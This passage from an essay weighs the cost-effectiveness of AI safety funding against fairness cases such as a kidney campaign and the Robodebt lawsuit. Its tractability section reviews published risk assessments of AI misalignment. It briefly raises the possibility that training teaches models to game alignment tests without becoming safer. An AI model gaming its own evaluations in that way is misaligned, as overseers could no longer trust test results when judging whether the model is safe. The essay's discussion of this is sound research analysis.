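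A large future multiplies the harm from work that backfires as much as the benefit from work that succeeds. It can justify spending more on work that helps, but it isn't evidence that the work helps.

### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell gave donors a different reason for caution in a 2011 post on its blog. He argued that a cost-effectiveness estimate is a noisy measurement, which people should combine with what they already know about how much good such projects usually do. The noisier the estimate, the closer the combined answer should stay to that prior expectation. Taking every estimate at face value favors the least studied projects, because their estimates are the most extreme.

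On a logarithmic scale, with bell-shaped uncertainty on both sides, the rule is:

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of the prior and e the spread of the estimate's error, both as standard deviations in powers of ten. Denkenberger's median is 12 times as good as the GiveWell benchmark. The 90% range of the 2022 model, $10 million to $5 billion per basis point, corresponds to an e of about 0.8. The outcome for four illustrative priors is:

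| Prior belief about such projects | Spread of the prior | Adjusted estimate, as a multiple of GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Typically as good as GiveWell's charities | Narrow (s = 0.5) | 2.0 |
| Typically as good as GiveWell's charities | Wide (s = 1) | 4.4 |
| Typically a tenth as good | Narrow (s = 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Typically a tenth as good | Wide (s = 1) | 1.7 |

AI safety is still more cost-effective in three cases, but by a factor much smaller than 12. The adjusted figures are medians. A donor who maximises expected value would use the mean, which is 1.6 to 3 times higher. With the mean, every case except the third is clearly above 1.

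The prior is also a guess. A sceptic can compare AI safety with all charitable projects, most of which are far worse than bednets, while a supporter can compare it with early work on neglected dangers, some of which did enormous good. Priors that allow for a few extraordinary successes also shrink large estimates less than a bell curve does. Karnofsky later worked on AI risk himself, so he evidently didn't think the argument ruled it out. The argument does make the estimate's error range as important as its central value. The range Denkenberger and colleagues gave covers only uncertainty about their inputs, and doubt about the model itself would widen it and shrink the estimate further.

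### Evidence on tractability

To estimate how much risk a doubling of safety work would remove, it would help to know how much past work has lowered the risk and whether current methods will keep working on more capable models.

The most relevant evidence on past work is a judgement by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

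That weakens any estimate that credits the field with risk it has already removed. Sempere's $27 million figure and one of the microdoom models both start from a guess about how much that is. If today's models are safe because they can't yet do much harm, the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence for or against those guesses. It doesn't show that the work fails either, since the conditions that would test it have not arrived. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

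The protection provided by AI models' limited capabilities shrinks every few months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report.

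The case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims are about alignment, namely that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, judging from experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and tests of the finished models. As the models improve, the claim about capabilities weakens, so the case depends more on the claims about alignment, and therefore on alignment work. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale.

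There is some evidence that current methods work on current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub wrote that most large language models seemed pretty well aligned, but was still very worried about later ones. By September 2026, after a run of misalignment incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety.

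Better scores on alignment tests can't establish how tractable safety work is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report such scores, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to game the tests. If doubling research halves a model's failure rate on a known test, it might remove half of the risk or none of it.

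People who agree about all this evidence can still disagree about tractability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's record, writes that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that the outlook looks grim for everyone if the problems are much harder. People who hold these two views of the problems disagree about r in the doubling rule, and neither side can cite a measurement of it.

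Funders could at least measure how money affects models' behaviour instead of guessing. A grant could pay one team to develop a technique and another to test it on behaviour the developers never saw, with the expected improvement written down in advance. FAR.AI's work on Gemini already provides a before-and-after comparison for one kind of behaviour. The link between behaviour and extinction would still be a guess.

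### The same test for the kidney and Robodebt estimates

The estimates for the two fairness cases depend on how much of the remedy the campaign or lawsuit caused and how much sooner the remedy came as a result, just as the AI safety estimates depend on r.

The illustrative kidney campaign cost $10 million. If a restored year is worth 20% more than a lost one, bringing the remedy forward by a year is worth 490 DALYs. To meet the American medical standard of $100,000 per DALY, the campaign had to avert 100 DALYs, which means bringing the remedy forward by about eleven weeks. If the campaign gets only half the credit, the remedy had to come about twenty-one weeks earlier. With full credit, but including the cost of four failed campaigns of the same size, the requirement rises to about a year.

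The same campaign could not match the cost-effectiveness of bednets. Bednets avert a DALY for roughly $70, so $10 million would have to avert about 143,000 DALYs, which would require the remedy to come nearly 300 years earlier. Valuing a restored year at twice as much as a lost one only cuts that to 58 years.

The simplest test for Robodebt is what share of the claimants' A$475 million resulted from the lawsuit. With legal costs of A$13.5 million, the case breaks even if that share was 2.8%. Subtracting the taxpayers' loss doubles the break-even share to 5.7%. If the further A$60 million in the settlement also counts as a cost, the two figures rise to 15% and 31%. It is then less certain that the case broke even, since the royal commission might have forced a payment anyway.

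The estimates vary less for AI ethics than for AI safety. The kidney estimates that put a moral weight on fairness run from $820 to $82,000 per DALY, a factor of 100. The AI safety estimates run from Sempere's $27 million per basis point to Jones's $0.9 trillion, a factor of more than 30,000. The uncertainty about AI ethics is also easier to reduce. The dates on which laboratories dropped the race multiplier could show how quickly the change was already spreading, and the royal commission's evidence might show whether anyone in the Australian government had planned to pay compensation before the lawyers came back.
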